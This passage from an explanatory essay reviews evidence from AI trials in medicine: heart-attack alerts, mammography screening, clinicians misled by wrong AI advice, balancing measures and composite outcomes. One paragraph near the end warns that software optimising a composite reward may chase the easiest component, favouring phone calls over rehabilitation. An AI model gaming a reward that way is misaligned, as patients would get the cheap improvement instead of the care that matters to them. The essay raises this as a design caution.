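Hadida Barzilai, Sudri and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care*, reviewed the 11 randomised trials they found up to November 2024. Five trials reported improvements in clinical events, six reported better diagnosis or earlier detection, and three reported better use of resources. Operational gains were often stronger than clinical ones. Improvements in outcomes such as death were less common, and many were small or significant only in subgroups.

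A Taiwanese trial with 43,234 patients tested an alert for heart attacks caused by a blocked artery. Among emergency department patients, the alert cut the median time from arrival to reopening the artery from 96 to 82 minutes, but secondary clinical outcomes did not differ significantly. In a Chinese trial, software that estimated blood flow from CT scans reduced the share of invasive angiograms (in which doctors thread a catheter to the heart) that found nothing to treat from 46.2% to 28.3%. Major cardiac events over the following year did not differ significantly. The Chinese patients still benefited from avoiding unnecessary invasive procedures, whereas reopening an artery 14 minutes sooner helps patients only if it reduces heart damage or deaths.

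Results also depend on whom the researchers count. In an English trial of screening for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, an algorithm picked out high-risk patients for testing. Of those who took the test, 9.4% received a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation or a related condition, compared with 4.9% of high-risk patients under usual care. But among all high-risk patients in the screening group, tested or not, the rate was 5.6%, not significantly different from the rate under usual care. Comparing all high-risk patients is fairer, because people who come for a test may differ from those who stay away. Hadida Barzilai and colleagues report both the 9.4% and 5.6% figures but use the 9.4% when they summarise the benefits of AI.

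Most of the 54 trials in Ceccarelli and colleagues' review reported clinical outcomes, but the review counts diagnostic accuracy and adherence to treatment among these. It classed 34 trials as reporting only clinical outcomes, three only organisational ones and 17 both. The reviewers acknowledge that several positive results are based on intermediate steps or engagement. In one trial, older adults with chronic pain engaged more with a morning routine when a voice assistant delivered it (74% against 58%), but this doesn't show that they were in less pain. In another, software cut the time doctors spent reviewing charts from 11.3 to 3.5 minutes, but asthma attacks did not fall significantly. Median follow-up across the 54 trials was about 12 weeks, and only two trials reported costs.

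### Balancing measures and patient-reported outcomes

A balancing measure tracks something that might get worse as the main outcome improves. To choose one, a hospital can ask how staff or software could hit the target while patients did worse. Length of stay would fall if doctors sent people home too early, so a trial of a tool meant to shorten stays should also count readmissions and deaths after discharge.

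*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes MASAI, a Swedish breast screening trial that randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading of their mammograms or to standard reading by two radiologists. Among the 105,934 women analysed, AI support reduced the reading workload by 44% and increased cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. Neither figure shows whether the new method missed more of the dangerous cancers. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or how often screening found cancers that would never have caused harm.

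A small trial can easily miss a rare harm. Suppose a tool raises the rate of a complication from 2% to 3%. A trial with 1,000 patients in each group would have only about a 30% chance of detecting a statistically significant increase, so a finding of "no significant increase in complications" would be little reassurance.

A worse result on a balancing measure also needs interpretation. Another Taiwanese trial gave doctors an AI alert when a hospital patient's electrocardiogram suggested a high risk of death. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% of those in the alert group died within 90 days, compared with 4.3% of those in the comparison group. The alert group also had more intensive care admissions (hazard ratio 1.40), which may be how the alert saved lives. But intensive care beds are limited, so a hospital adopting the alert should check whether other patients wait longer for a bed.

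Some harms go unrecorded unless somebody asks the patient. None of the 11 heart trials measured patient-reported outcomes, which are patients' own answers to standard questions about pain, function, quality of life and the like. Alharbi, Alharbi and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy and Effectiveness of AI-Powered Systems in Patient Counseling, Education, and Management*, found a similar gap in 39 studies of eye care. These studies often tested whether the AI's information was accurate and readable, but they reported satisfaction, safety and adherence inconsistently.

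Trials can measure outcomes closer to patients' concerns. One trial in Ceccarelli and colleagues' review included 129 people considering a knee replacement. Those who used an AI decision aid scored 20 percentage points higher on a measure of decision quality and had better function four to six months later.

Patients' answers have limitations too. Sengupta and Panda point out that the steps on such scales may not be equal, so a drop in pain from 8 to 6 may not mean the same as a drop from 4 to 2. The average can also look too good if the sickest patients don't complete the questionnaire.

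### Can a clinician supply what the target leaves out?

Defenders of narrow tools often argue that a clinician makes the final decision and can consider everything the tool ignores. Insurers make a similar argument about the doctors who review denials.

Experiments show, however, that wrong advice often misleads clinicians. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnostic study with 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made an accurate decision ten times as likely (presumably this refers to odds, since a probability above 10% cannot rise tenfold). Incorrect advice made participants significantly less accurate than they were without AI. Junior staff and non-specialists were more likely to agree with wrong answers, and participants deferred more when an answer was harder to check.

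Explanations and training are only partial remedies. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who saw a misleading answer from the model often kept their original diagnosis or did worse on a second attempt. Showing them the model's reasoning did not help, though the estimates were very imprecise. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found that more senior trainees in breast imaging were much less susceptible, but the experiment was small and used written cases instead of scans. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice misled even doctors trained to use AI.

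Clinicians can also ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases with or without a language model. Doctors scored 76% with the model and 74% without it, which was not a statistically significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. A later trial found a modest benefit, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. In Denmark, software analysed emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest, but dispatchers often disregarded its alerts and did not recognise significantly more cases.

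Counting how often clinicians override a tool doesn't show whether the overrides improve decisions. Suppose a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Clinicians correct 40 of its 100 mistakes but also replace 45 of its right answers with wrong ones. The final decisions are then right in 895 cases, five fewer than if clinicians had always followed the tool.

There is little direct evidence that patients benefit when clinicians override AI. In a trial of 3,495 heart ultrasound studies, cardiologists substantially changed 16.8% of the AI's initial assessments and 27.2% of those made by sonographers, the specialists who perform the scans. The trial treated the cardiologists' final assessments as correct, so it can't show whether their changes improved accuracy.

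These experiments mostly test whether clinicians notice a wrong answer to the question the AI was asked. A target that is too narrow causes a different problem, where the answer is right for the disease but wrong for the patient. Clinicians might be better at catching this, because they can have information the tool lacks, such as that the patient lives alone. But the doctors who helped select patients for care management did little to correct the cost score. Researchers could test whether clinicians catch such errors by repeating Weiner's undercover-patient study and giving some of the doctors an AI recommendation that ignores the patient's circumstances.

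Clinicians may also lose the skills they need to check the software. Sánchez reports a study in which doctors' adenoma detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI routinely. The study compared periods before and after the change, so something else may have caused the decline.

### Combining several outcomes

Developers can instead widen the target. The simplest way is to use a composite outcome, which counts a patient if any of several events occurs. Composites give a trial more events to analyse, but the most common event, which is often the least serious, can dominate the result. The table shows an invented trial with 1,000 patients in each group and counts each patient once, by their worst event.

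| Worst event within 90 days | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 | 36 |
| Return to hospital | 70 | 70 |
| Emergency visit only | 300 | 234 |
| Any of these | 400 | 340 |

The composite falls by 15%, with 66 fewer emergency visits but six more deaths. The extra deaths could easily be due to chance, but a report that gave only the total would hide them. Weighting the events would help, but somebody has to choose the weights. Here the tool looks harmful to anyone who thinks a death is more than 11 times as bad as an emergency visit.

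Similar overall results can also hide differences. In one of the trials that Ceccarelli and colleagues reviewed, 368 people at risk of diabetes received lifestyle coaching from either AI or a person. A composite goal was met by 31.7% of the AI group and 31.9% of the human-coached group. These figures alone don't show whether the two groups met the goal in the same way.

Software that optimises a composite outcome may concentrate on whichever part is easiest to improve. If a phone call can prevent an emergency visit, while helping someone walk again takes months of rehabilitation, a reward that counts both equally will favour phone calls.

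Sengupta and Panda argue that patients can often say which outcome matters more to them but can rarely give stable numerical weights. They suggest rules that don't let a good result on one outcome make up for a bad result on another. A rule might reject any treatment that falls below a minimum on some outcome, or compare treatments on the most important outcome first. These rules avoid exact weights but still require value judgements. Somebody has to set the minimum, and a rule that strictly put survival first would favour an operation that added one day of life but took away the patient's independence.

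They also suggest choosing the treatment with the smallest maximum regret, which is the most a patient could lose by not having chosen the other option. If survival mattered most to Margaret, the hypothetical patient with a tumour, the operation scored 0.70 and the drug 0.63. If independence mattered most, the operation scored 0.56 and the drug 0.68. She could lose up to 0.12 by choosing the operation and up to 0.07 by choosing the drug, so this rule favours the drug. The rule needs only a range of plausible weights, but that range has to come from Margaret. If she were sure that survival mattered most, the operation would be the better choice.
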